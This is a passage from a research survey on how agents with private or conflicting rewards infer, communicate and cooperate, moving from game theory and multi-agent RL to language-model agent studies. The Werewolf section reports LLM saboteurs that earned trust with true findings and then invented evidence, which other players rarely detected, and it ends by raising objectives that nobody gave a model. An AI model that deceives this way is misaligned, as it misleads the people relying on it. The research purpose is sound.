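The assumption matters much less for purely selfish agents. An agent with λ = 0 doesn't use anyone else's reward, and two sufficiently different groups are enough to identify its own reward up to a constant. The proof still requires the agents to have reached equilibrium, which agents with private rewards may never do. *MA-UITD* (2026) looks for rewards that make each agent's recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, given what that agent predicted the others would do. It doesn't claim to recover the true rewards.

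### Watching agents that are still learning

An agent that is still learning makes choices that don't reflect its reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees a single learner's actions but not its rewards. If the observer knows only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action the learner likes best and, in general, nothing more. To do this, it can simply guess that the learner's latest action is its favourite. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total regret of these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's.

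A simple example proves that nothing more is possible. A learner that always picks the first action has no regret if that action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, but it also has no regret if all the actions give the same reward, so an observer can't tell which is true.

An observer can learn more if the learner picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is its current estimate of the action's reward and approaches the true value over time. The frequencies then reveal its second and third choices as well as its first. If it ends up choosing three actions 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and β is 1, the first action's reward is ln(70/20), or about 1.25, higher than the second's and about 1.95 higher than the third's. An observer who wrongly took β to be 2 would infer differences half as large. The reward must also stay fixed, so this method doesn't work for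 a novelty bonus that fades.

Mistakes can also be informative when the observer knows something about how the learner improves. For example, a beginner that tries three routes and abandons one early and another late reveals how it ranks those two, unlike an expert that always takes the fastest. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found that, in several simulated domains, learners could reveal more than demonstrators with a fixed policy, often even if the observer had the details of the learning rule wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers the reward from successive changes in a learner's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) reconstructs the learner's changing policies from observed behaviour, then trains a neural network to estimate the reward, and reports success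 on simple motion-planning problems. These results are consistent with the impossibility proof, which has to cover every learner with vanishing regret, including one that never makes an informative mistake.

All of this concerns one learner in a fixed environment. For several learners in a game, Zhang and colleagues propose that an outsider, the principal, pay them. The principal sets a payment for each action and keeps adjusting the payments to minimise the agent's total reward, while the agent tries to maximise it. If the agent prefers action A to action B by 0.3, the payment for B settles, on average, at 0.3 more than the payment for A. This leaves the agent indifferent between the two and reveals its preference. With several agents, the principal also sends signals so that it can study one agent at a time. The number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the number of joint actions,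 and the agents can use any learning rule with vanishing regret. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) uses payments in a similar way, including in games with successive moves.

This method is hard to apply to self-generated rewards. The principal's incentive has to add a known amount to the agent's reward, but an agent that computes its own reward may not value money or points. The principal would have to offer novelty or energy instead, and would first need to know which of them the agent values.

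### Predicting others from local observation

An agent that only needs to respond well to its partners doesn't have to know their rewards if it can predict their actions. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) compared agents that relied on such predictions with agents that could see the others' rewards. Groups of five played Clean Up, a game that rewards agents for eating apples, which grow only if some agent cleans a distant river. Each agent saw a 15-by-15 square around itself.

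The "social influence" agents trained a network to predict their visible neighbours' next actions from their own observations and recent actions, and rewarded themselves for influencing those actions. Another group saw everyone's rewards and paid a penalty for departing from a preset balance between their own reward and the others' average. The groups that saw rewards collected more reward, and the best of these groups split clearly into cleaners and eaters. Social influence did about as well as ordinary curiosity, and both did only slightly better than no intrinsic reward.

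This doesn't show how much knowing others' rewards helped, because the agents that saw those rewards also had a built-in reason to care about them. Selfish agents that could see the same rewards would have been a better comparison. The gap between these two kinds of agent nearly disappeared in Harvest, a game where every agent has a reason not to strip the apple trees bare.

### Asking a partner with different interests

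An agent could also ask its partner. Communication that has no direct effect on rewards and commits nobody to anything is called cheap talk. A partner with different interests may have reason to mislead, but Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much information cheap talk can still convey.

Suppose a scout sees a fault at some point θ on a track, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It sends a message to a repairer, which then chooses a point y to go to. The repairer loses (y − θ)², so it wants to go exactly to the fault. The scout loses (y − θ − b)², so it wants the repairer to go b past the fault. Both know the bias b.

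The scout can't report θ exactly, because if the repairer believed exact reports, the scout would gain by adding b. It can only name a stretch of track, and the repairer goes to the middle of that stretch. At the border between two stretches, the scout must be indifferent between naming either one, so its preferred place must lie halfway between their midpoints. This makes each stretch 4b longer than the one before. For N stretches to fit on the track, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1.

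With a bias of 0.05, at most three stretches fit, with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the scout can send at most three distinct messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more, not even two fit, and the scout can't convey any information. At any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the repairer ignores everything the scout says. The follower in the Goal-coordination game had much less reason to distrust its leader.

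In Crawford and Sobel's model, the state is private but the bias is public. When agents have private rewards, the bias is private too. Two cases in the same model show that this can help or hurt.

Suppose first that the bias is 0.25, equally likely to be in either direction, and only the scout knows which. If the direction were public, the scout's message would carry no information, but because it is private, the scout can usefully say "near" or "far". A scout that wants the repairer to go further says "far" whenever θ exceeds 0.25, and one with the opposite bias says it only when θ exceeds 0.75. The two exaggerations partly offset each other, so the repairer goes to 0.31 on hearing "near" and to 0.69 on hearing "far". The repairer's average loss falls from 0.083 with no information to 0.048.

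Suppose the scout is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.6. If the bias were public, an unbiased scout could report every fault exactly, and a biased one could convey no information. When the bias is private, the biased scout always claims that the fault is far away. The unbiased scout can still report exactly any fault closer than about 0.59, but the repairer can't distinguish its reports of more distant faults from the biased scout's claims, so it goes to 0.59 in response to all of them. The repairer's average loss rises from 0.042 to 0.057, so here it would benefit from knowing the scout's reward.

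### Negotiating with hidden values

In an early experiment with learning agents, *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent valued each kind of item at a random amount hidden from the other. They took turns until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and got nothing if they ran out of turns. One communication channel carried proposals, which bound the proposer if the other agent accepted. Another carried strings of symbols with no preset meaning. Agents could have either channel, both or neither. Selfish agents received the value of their own items, while "prosocial" agents each received the combined value of both agents' items.

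The table shows the average joint value as a share of the maximum:

| Agents | Proposals | Symbols | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.81 to 0.95 (middle half of games) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Selfish agents did no better with free symbols than with no communication. They mostly repeated a single symbol, whatever their hidden values were. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the second agent's hidden values from the messages. It was right 81% of the time for prosocial agents but only 25% for selfish ones, close to its 20% accuracy without messages. Among prosocial agents, the second agent reported its values and the first used them to find the best division.

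Selfish agents did use binding proposals. In one game with five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, both agents began by asking for more than they eventually got. The last proposal gave them items worth 37 and 35, a total of 72 out of a possible 77. An agent reveals something about its values by what it gives up, and misrepresenting them in a binding proposal is risky because the other agent may accept it.

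The prosocial agents had a common reward, so their only obstacle was not knowing each other's private values. Talking raised their result only from 0.95 to 0.99. Giving silent agents a common reward raised it from 0.77 to 0.95, so most of the loss in this game came from diverging objectives. The result for selfish agents agrees with Crawford and Sobel's for large biases, but it is weaker evidence than a theorem, because learners may fail to find an informative equilibrium even when one exists. Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish agents might learn to talk if they met repeatedly and could punish lies. They mention work by Jacob Crandall and others in which signals helped agents cooperate, although the designers had fixed the signals' meanings in advance.

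In a final experiment, one agent negotiated with a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. When it could tell its partners apart by name, its network learned to group them by the kind of reward they had, based only on how they negotiated. This helped selfish agents in particular. With one prosocial agent in the community and only the proposal channel open, a selfish first mover took a 0.96 share of the value from that agent when it could see names, compared with 0.81 when it could not. An agent that expects such treatment has a reason to hide its reward.

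## What can make agents with different rewards act together?

If agents have reason to hide their rewards, cooperation can't depend on voluntary disclosure. Researchers have tried several other ways to bring agents with different rewards to act together, which differ in what the agents need to know and in who has to put the arrangement in place:

| Remedy | What agents need to know | Who has to impose it |
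|---|---|---|
| Internal rewards designed for a team | The team's reward | A designer who can shape every agent's reward |
| Payments between agents | What the recipient wants and how it learns | Whoever builds the recipient, which must accept payments |
| Shared rewards | Each other's rewards, in a common unit | Someone who can measure rewards and enforce the shares |
| Advice under a contract | For the adviser, the other agent's reward | Someone who can enforce the adviser's promise and its fee |
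| Selection | Nothing, or a reliable sign of a partner's preferences | Whatever process copies successful rewards |

### Rewards designed for a team

A team with a shared reward may do better if each agent follows a different internal one. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) explain in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* that a reward both evaluates behaviour and guides an agent's planning and learning. An agent that can plan only a few moves ahead may score better on the team's reward if a different reward guides it.

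An earlier version of the study, by Liu, Singh and colleagues, *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, defines the best set of guiding rewards as

(R₁*, …, Rₙ*) = argmax E[U(h)],

where h is a history of everyone's observations and actions, and U(h) is the average team reward over that history. The expectation covers the histories that agents produce when R₁, …, Rₙ guide them. The best guiding rewards therefore depend on the agents' limitations as well as on the task.

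In one test, two agents lived in a small grid with a shelter at the bottom and five walled corridors at the top. The shelter broke down with probability 0.3 at each step, and food appeared at the end of one corridor at a time. The team gained reward for gathering food and lost reward while the shelter was broken. The agents couldn't communicate, so each predicted its partner's moves from past behaviour. Each agent's guiding reward was the team reward plus a weighted bonus for visiting places it hadn't been to recently. A module inside each agent adjusted the weight to raise the team reward.

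Usually, one agent learned a slightly positive coefficient, which sent it out to look for food, and the other learned a slightly negative one, which kept it near the shelter. With the same computing time per decision, these agents earned more team reward than agents that followed the team reward directly, even though learning the coefficients took some of that time. Agents that could plan far enough ahead divided the work just as well without the extra rewards. In another task, where two agents had to corner a prey and didn't need separate roles, pairs did best when both had to use the same learned reward.

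The two agents in the shelter task had different internal rewards, and neither disclosed its own. They still worked together because both adjusted their rewards to serve the same team objective.

Later methods applied this idea to neural networks. In LIIR (2019), each agent maximises the discounted sum of the team reward and λ times its own learned intrinsic reward. In *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed a successor, LIGHT, which bases the intrinsic reward on rules. They used decision trees to extract rules from recorded play and kept those that matched human knowledge. In a simulated battle, for example, a unit with fewer than 15 health points should move instead of attacking. The further an agent's action preferences are from the rule's, the more reward it loses. LIGHT outperformed LIIR on foraging and battle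 tasks where the team reward was rare, but did worse when random preferences replaced the rules.

Agents can also share a team objective while caring about different things along the way. Suppose two cars meet at a crossing without traffic lights. If both give priority to speed, they may collide, and if both give priority to safety, they may both wait. They do best if one favours speed and the other safety. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give agent i the payoff

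Uᵢ = J(team) + pᵢ · Jᵢ,

where Jᵢ lists its results on several individual objectives and pᵢ contains the weights it puts on them. A planner chooses each agent's weights from what that agent observes. It learns to raise the team reward, and gets a bonus when the agents' weights differ.

Over three training runs, this method always succeeded at a task where two agents had to cover two landmarks, while the best of three standard methods succeeded 80% of the time. The accompanying theorem shows that having different weights helps the team if each agent gives more weight to the objectives through which it contributes most. Learning slowed when the bonus for being different was too large.

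All these methods need a team reward to identify which internal rewards work well, and two robots from rival firms may not have one. The homeostatic coupling described earlier doesn't need a team reward, but a designer still has to build concern for the partner into each agent.

### Agents that pay each other

Without a common designer, an agent could try to change its partner's reward itself. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents LIO, a method for building agents that learn to do this. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting therefore always raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. If a player transfers 1.5 of its reward to its partner for cooperating instead of defecting, each ends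 up 0.5 better off.

LIO agents learn what to pay by repeating four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each agent has an incentive function, which uses its own observation and the others' actions to set a payment to each of them, between 0 and a fixed maximum.
2. Each recipient adds the payments to its reward from the environment and updates its policy.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
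4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environment reward in the new episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the previous one.

In the last step, the agent has to work out how a different payment would have changed its partner's policy, and how that change would have affected its own reward. For agent i, the calculation is

effect of i's payments on i's reward = Σⱼ (effect of the payments on j's new policy) × (effect of j's new policy on i's reward).

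The payer therefore needs a model of how the recipient learns. Yang and colleagues also tried giving ordinary learners an extra action for paying a partner, which sometimes worked, but the results varied widely between runs. A payment usually takes many episodes to change the recipient's behaviour, while an ordinary learner looks for the benefits of an action within the same episode.

Yang and colleagues proved that two idealised LIO agents learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They also tested the method in an "Escape Room", where one agent has to pull a lever so that another can leave through a door. Leaving brings a reward of 10 and each move a penalty of 1, so the best total for two agents is 9. Ordinary learners stayed put or rushed to the door, and their total was negative. Pairs of LIO agents came close to 9, and groups of three, in which two had to pull the lever, came close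 to their maximum of 8.

In a two-player version of Cleanup, where agents pick apples and clean a polluted river, one LIO agent cleaned while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Their combined reward was almost as high as that of a central learner trained to maximise it. At several points in training, the harvester gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it rewarded misses too, perhaps because the cleaner had stopped missing and the harvester had unlearned the distinction.

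When one agent rewards another for cooperating, the two may not gain equally. When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. Their game rewards added up to about −3. If the LIO agent transferred 1.1 in reward to its partner, it would end up with −1.1 and the partner with −1.9. Both would do better than under mutual defection, but the LIO agent would get most of the gain.

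In the main version of LIO, each agent has direct access to the other agents' policies and updates. A decentralised version, in which an agent estimates each partner's policy from its actions, also solved the Escape Room, though more slowly. But the agent still needs to know what its partner observes, what rewards the partner receives, and that the partner learns by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues argue that any rational use of incentives requires this information. An agent whose partner has a private reward would first have to infer that reward.

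LIO recipients also can't refuse a payment, which always counts towards their reward. Agents that generate their own rewards might not value payments, a problem an outside principal also faces. Forcing them to count payments would create another problem because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, other agents could use payments to exploit them.

### Sharing rewards

Agents could also exchange permanent stakes in each other's results, as firms do when they buy each other's shares. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) studies which outcomes this can produce. In the paper, Aᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's loss that agent j bears. Under "budget balance", the shares of each agent's loss add up to 1, so the total loss stays the same.

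In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent contributes an amount x between 0 and 1, and agent 1's loss is

x₁² + (1 − x₂)².

Agent 2's loss has the same form with the roles reversed. Selfish agents contribute nothing and lose 1 each. If both contributed half, they would lose only 0.5 each. When agent 1 bears part of both losses, its best contribution is

x₁ = A₂₁/(A₁₁ + A₂₁),

so it contributes half if it has equal stakes in both.

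Budget balance limits what sharing can achieve. Agent 1 contributes more than half if A₂₁ is greater than A₁₁. Since A₂₁ = 1 − A₂₂, this happens when A₁₁ + A₂₂ is less than 1, and the condition for agent 2 is the same. So both agents contribute more than half, both contribute less, or both contribute exactly half. No balanced arrangement can make one contribute 0.8 and the other 0.2, even if that split would suit some wider goal. Kwon and colleagues prove that agents can reach every combination of contributions if they can ignore part of the losses.

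Sharing rewards helps even less when they are exactly opposed or identical. In a two-player zero-sum game that Kwon and colleagues analyse, no balanced shares move the learners closer to the equilibrium. If all agents have the same reward, any balanced mixture of their rewards equals that reward.

To set up these shares, someone has to measure every agent's losses in a common unit. If losses are private, an agent could exaggerate its own to make its partner work harder for it.

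### Advice and contracts

The scout in Crawford and Sobel's model couldn't commit to honest reports. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, consider an adviser, the Sender, that can. The other agent, the Receiver, makes all the moves but sees less than the Sender. Before each episode, the Sender announces a probability p. At each step, it recommends the action that is best for the Receiver with probability p, and otherwise the one that is best for the Sender.

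One example is a professor who writes recommendation letters. One student in three is strong. A recruiter gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. If the professor recommends every strong student and half of the weak ones, a recommended student is equally likely to be strong or weak. The recruiter then breaks even on average by hiring everyone recommended, and two-thirds of the students are hired, compared with one-third if the professor recommended only the strong ones.

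In general, the Sender does best with the lowest p that still makes its advice worth following:

p = (U₀ − V_S)/(V_R − V_S),

or 0 if this is negative. Here U₀ is what the Receiver earns alone, V_R is what it earns by following the advice that is best for itself, and V_S is what it earns by following the advice that is best for the Sender. The recruiter's values are 0, 1/3 and −1/3, so p is 1/2. A Receiver that can do well alone has a higher U₀ and so gets more honest advice.

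Sreenivas and Larson then varied how far the two agents' rewards diverged. In a 10-by-10 grid, the Receiver collected apples and diamonds but was rewarded only for apples, so its reward vector was (1, 0). The Sender's was (cos θ, sin θ). At θ = 0° the two agents had the same reward, at 90° the Sender was rewarded only for diamonds, and at 180° it lost 1 for each apple. The Sender saw the whole grid, while the Receiver saw either one or five cells in each direction and learned whether to follow the Sender's advice.

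In some experiments the Sender could also demand a share c of the Receiver's reward for its advice. If the Receiver refused, it got no advice for that episode. The table gives the average reward per episode over ten training runs, with the Receiver's first and the Sender's second:

| Angle | Sees 1 cell, free advice | Sees 1 cell, contract | Sees 5 cells, free advice | Sees 5 cells, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
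| 0° | 53.7, 53.7 | 6.3, 78.5 | 53.7, 53.7 | 20.1, 81.0 |
| 30° | 45.2, 50.3 | 3.4, 83.1 | 48.6, 43.1 | 17.5, 70.5 |
| 45° | 33.2, 49.5 | 5.5, 69.3 | 46.6, 32.2 | 20.8, 56.7 |
| 60° | 11.0, 49.4 | 3.8, 50.5 | 43.3, 18.2 | 23.6, 34.0 |
| 90° | −6.3, 47.7 | −3.4, 34.8 | 35.3, −3.4 | 20.2, 6.5 |
| 180° | −6.2, −35.4 | −8.4, −33.9 | 31.8, −74.8 | 11.3, −55.0 |

When advice was free, the agent in the weaker position suffered most of the loss from disagreement. As the angle rose from 0° to 90°, the short-sighted Receiver's reward fell by 60 and the Sender's by only 6. With the longer-sighted Receiver, the Sender lost 57 and the Receiver 18. Even so, selfish advice was better than none for the short-sighted Receiver. Without advice, it averaged −20.8 and the longer-sighted Receiver averaged 11.7.

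A contract gives the Sender a stake in the Receiver's success. Sreenivas and Larson calculate that full honesty becomes the Sender's best policy once its share, c, exceeds the Sender's loss from honest advice divided by the Receiver's gain. For the professor this ratio is 1, so no share below 100% is enough. But in the grid, contracts changed the agents' behaviour at intermediate angles. At 60°, the short-sighted Receiver collected 46 apples per episode with a contract instead of 31 without one, and 31 diamonds instead of 62.

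But the Receiver rarely benefited. At angles below 90°, the Sender typically demanded at least 80% of the short-sighted Receiver's reward and about 60% of the longer-sighted one's. Contracts gave the Sender a larger share of the reward, but the two agents' combined reward was lower than with free advice in all twelve cases, sometimes only slightly. At 0°, where the agents wanted exactly the same thing, the short-sighted Receiver's contract reduced the total from 107 to 85. A Receiver with a better search method of its own kept more of its reward. In the short-sighted case at 0°, it kept 24.9 instead of 6.3.

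The Sender in these experiments knows the Receiver's reward completely and can compute the best policy for either agent. Sreenivas and Larson suggest that online platforms could approximate this knowledge by watching how their sellers respond. Sreenivas and Larson also assume that someone enforces the contract. If its reward were private, the Receiver could report a smaller one and pay less.

### Selecting rewards over generations

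Selection could in principle produce compatible rewards without any agent knowing another's, if rewards that lead to success spread. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) combined evolution with learning in groups of five agents that played the games Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent added an intrinsic reward to the reward it got for apples, and a small neural network computed this intrinsic reward from all five players' recent or expected rewards. The network stayed fixed while the agents learned, and its weights evolved more slowly across a population of 50.

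Evolutionary theory predicts that altruism won't evolve this way if agents meet at random and each passes on its own reward network. An altruist helps everyone, including selfish agents, which then leave more copies. The researchers therefore changed what evolution selected:

- In assortative matching, they grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been. In Cleanup, they measured this by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning.
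- In shared reward evolution, all five agents in an episode used the same reward network but had separate policies. Policies spread according to their own agent's score, and reward networks according to the whole group's.

The researchers report that shared reward evolution resolved both dilemmas without a hand-designed reward. This method requires someone who can give every member of a group the same internal reward and judge that reward by the group's total score. Assortative matching lets each agent keep its own reward, but it needs a reliable sign of how cooperative each agent is, which the researchers note is not normally available.

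Economists have studied the same question with mathematical models in which preferences guide behaviour but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that a stable outcome must be efficient if players can observe each other's preferences. Otherwise, it must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, which may be inefficient.

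The prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report shows why. Suppose everyone defects and earns 1, and a few newcomers appear who prefer to do whatever their partner does. If preferences are visible, two newcomers can recognise each other, cooperate and earn 3 each. A newcomer who meets a defector defects and earns 1, like everyone else, so newcomers earn more on average and spread. If preferences are hidden, a newcomer has to act the same way with everyone. One that cooperates usually earns 0, because most of its partners defect, and its preferences die out.

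Privacy doesn't rule out cooperative preferences altogether. In 2013, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied players with hidden preferences who are more likely than chance to meet others of their own kind. They found that evolution favours players who maximise

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

where π(x, y) is the material payoff of playing x against y. The second term is what a player would earn if its partner did the same as it does. The stable weight κ equals the degree of assortment in matching, which is 0 if players meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own kind.

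In the same prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if κ is at least 1/2. At κ = 0, players maximise only their own payoff, and both defect. Agents with private rewards could therefore evolve to cooperate if something outside them sorted similar agents together, even if no agent could tell what its partner wanted.

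### Different ideas of fairness

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but many other games have several, and the players prefer different ones. Stastny and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that agents willing to cooperate can still fail to do so in such games because they have different standards for choosing between the outcomes.

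Suppose the couple choosing between the opera and the football now get 4 and 1 if both go to the opera, 2 each if both go to the football, and nothing if they separate. If they want to maximise their total payoff, they should choose the opera, which gives 5 against 4. If they want to maximise the worse-off person's payoff, they should choose the football, which gives 2 against 1. If they want to maximise the product of their average payoffs, they should toss a coin, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, against 4 for either fixed choice. If each insists on a different principle, they may go separately and get nothing. In the original, symmetric version, a coin toss treats both alike and doesn't reduce their total payoff, so every impartial principle allows it.

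Stastny and colleagues tested this with two kinds of learning agent. LOLA takes its partner's learning into account. The other, a form of tit-for-tat, learns to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and punishes partners that depart from the resulting policy. The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar grid game, the pairs usually cooperated. In games with several competing cooperative outcomes, performance fell slightly when both agents had trained on the same welfare measure, and sharply when they had trained on different ones.

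The experiments gave agents full information about each other's rewards, so private rewards didn't cause these failures. Privacy would add another difficulty, because self-generated rewards have no common unit. If the second person's payoffs were ten times as large, their preferences and behaviour would stay the same. But maximising the total would now mean choosing the football (22 against 14), and helping the worse-off person would mean choosing the opera (4 against 2). Only the product rule would still lead to the coin toss.

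The agents' designers could agree on a welfare measure beforehand. For cases where they can't, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies. They define a norm as a set of policies to follow, a test for departures, and a punishment for them. A norm-adaptive agent can follow more than one norm and chooses between them based on what has happened so far. If its partner keeps going to the opera, for example, the agent can treat this as a different idea of fairness and go along with it instead of punishing it. Designers could also adopt a higher-order norm for resolving such disagreements, though they might disagree about that norm too.

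Norm-adaptive policies increased cooperation significantly in the researchers' experiments, but some failures remained. The remaining obstacle is a trade-off between cooperating with many kinds of partner and avoiding exploitation. If the second person accepts either norm, a partner who insists on the opera can limit them to a payoff of 1. Insisting on the football guards against this, but if both people insist, neither gets anything.

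## Do language-model agents with private objectives show the same problems?

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a written description of its situation, called a prompt, and carries out the action the model writes in reply. In most experiments with several such agents, the researchers write each agent's objective into its prompt, and the agent doesn't compute a reward. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed during play, so the agent can adapt only through the record of past events in its prompt. These experiments therefore provide evidence about how agents interact when their objectives are hidden or different, but very little about whether learning would be stable.

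### One player with a different objective

In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) changed the objective of one player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Two of the eight players are Werewolves. The other six form the village team: four ordinary Villagers, a Seer who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who protects one player each night. The Werewolves try to kill a player every night. Every day the survivors talk and then vote secretly on whom to expel. The village team wins by expelling both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they are as numerous as the remaining members of the village team.

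The chosen player kept its role but received one of three objectives: to win with its team, to stay alive whichever team won, or to make its own team lose. The researchers tested four models (Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini) in all four roles, with 30 games for each objective. To save computing time, they counted some of the normal games towards several roles.

In normal games, the village won about 71% of the time. A single saboteur on the village team lowered that rate significantly in all twelve combinations of model and role. A saboteur Seer caused the largest fall, 57 percentage points. Saboteur Seers typically won the others' trust with real findings and then invented evidence against innocent players.

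Players who wanted only to survive did less damage. They lowered the village's win rate by about 14 points on average, and only one of the twelve comparisons was significant. With 30 games per objective, a 14-point fall in a single comparison is only about one standard error, but the average over all twelve is about 2.8 standard errors, even if the roles shared all their normal games, so the damage is probably real. The selfish players gained little, since they didn't survive significantly more often. They could look like Werewolves when they kept quiet, and speaking up made them targets.

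The table shows how some behaviour changed with the objective:

| Behaviour | Win with team | Survive | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor protects itself (Qwen) | 5.7% | 38.0% | 17.1% |
| Doctor protects itself (Gemma) | 15.3% | 70.3% | 59.7% |
| Seer's statements that reveal its role or findings (all models) | 53% | 37% | 45% |

The players also wrote private reasoning before each public statement. Fauchard and colleagues converted these texts into lists of numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers, and sorted them into three clusters. The clusters of private reasoning largely matched the three objectives, except for the Werewolf, whose first two objectives are almost the same because it can survive to the end only if its team wins. The public statements overlapped heavily across objectives.

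This contrast may exaggerate how much the players' strategies differed. Players often restated their objective in their reasoning, for example "My sole objective is survival", which would help separate the clusters even if the strategies were similar. Their private actions are better evidence of a difference. Doctors protected themselves more often when their only objective was to survive, and saboteurs voted very differently from loyal players. But the votes were secret, and the other players hardly changed how often they voted against the saboteur.

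The Seer's figures show that the public statements weren't identical either. These figures come from counting characteristic phrases, so they are better evidence of the direction of a change than of its size. Another player would struggle to notice the change, because it sees one game at a time and the whole group makes at most eight statements a day.

Twice a day, the researchers asked each player whether anyone had an objective that didn't fit their role, and explained what selfish players and saboteurs were. For every model, role and objective, the other players answered more than 90% of the time that there was no such player. These players had no earlier games with the same player to compare, whereas Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred altruism from hundreds of recorded runs. Untrained players therefore rarely notice a changed objective, but a trained observer might still find signs of it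 in what players say.

### Own energy or everyone's energy

The Werewolf players had hidden objectives. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, compared individual and shared objectives in a simulation where agents could see one another's energy and recent actions. Five agents, each using a different small model, played for up to 30 rounds. Every piece of text they generated used up energy:

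cost = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and S is the size of the model in billions of parameters. Writing 2,000 tokens costs 60 units for a model of size 4 and 90 for one of size 9. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units by answering multiple-choice questions correctly, and split the reward if several of them answered the same one. An agent that ran out of energy stopped until another agent donated some.

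All the prompts told agents to stay active. In one condition they also told each agent to maximise its own energy, and in the other to maximise the total energy of the group. The researchers ran each condition five times. No agent donated under the individual objective, so the table gives donations only for the shared one:

| Agent (model size) | Rounds active, individual | Rounds active, shared | Donations as share of actions, shared | Energy earned per unit spent, individual | Energy earned per unit spent, shared |
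|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| 2 (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| 3 (4) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 4 (8) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 (9) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.36 |

As in Yoshida and Man's experiments with homeostatic rewards, agents helped one another only when the others' energy counted towards their own objective. But the help made little difference overall. On average, the five agents were active for a combined 112 of a possible 150 rounds under the shared objective, compared with 109 under the individual one.

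Almost all the donations went to the two larger models, which earned back less than half of the energy they spent. At agent 5's rate of 0.36, a donation of 100 units would bring back about 36. Reviving that agent therefore probably lowered the group's total energy, which the donors were supposed to maximise. The donors' own ratios also fell, partly because donations appear to count as spending. A shared objective removed the conflict between the agents, but they still misjudged how to maximise the group's energy.

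The agents seem to have treated donations as a way to rescue others. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra penalty for larger models, no agent ran out of energy, and none donated under either objective.

Individual objectives rarely led to open sabotage. In a further experiment, an agent could spend 10 units and its turn to make a question worthless to everyone. Only agent 4 did this, four times across all runs and only under the individual objective. When agents exchanged recommendations before each round, they pursued their own interests more subtly. Under the individual objective, they more often recommended the same question to several others while avoiding it themselves, which would make the others split any reward.

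Even so, the recommendations helped agents coordinate. Without them, agents chose the same question 21.0 times per run instead of 12.8 under the individual objective, and 21.4 times instead of 8.6 under the shared one.

Five runs are too few to measure small effects. For example, agent 1 ran out of energy in two of the five runs under the shared objective, so a different outcome in one run would change that rate from 40% to 20% or 60%. Each model was also used for only one agent, so it is hard to separate the effect of model size from other differences between the models.

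### Objectives that nobody wrote down

The researchers set the objectives in both experiments. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, January 2026) argues that language models can also develop objectives that nobody gave them. It considers systems in which a supervising agent delegates tasks to other agents and combines their results. Economists call the one who delegates the principal and the one who does the task the agent, and they study what happens when the agent knows more than the principal and has different goals.

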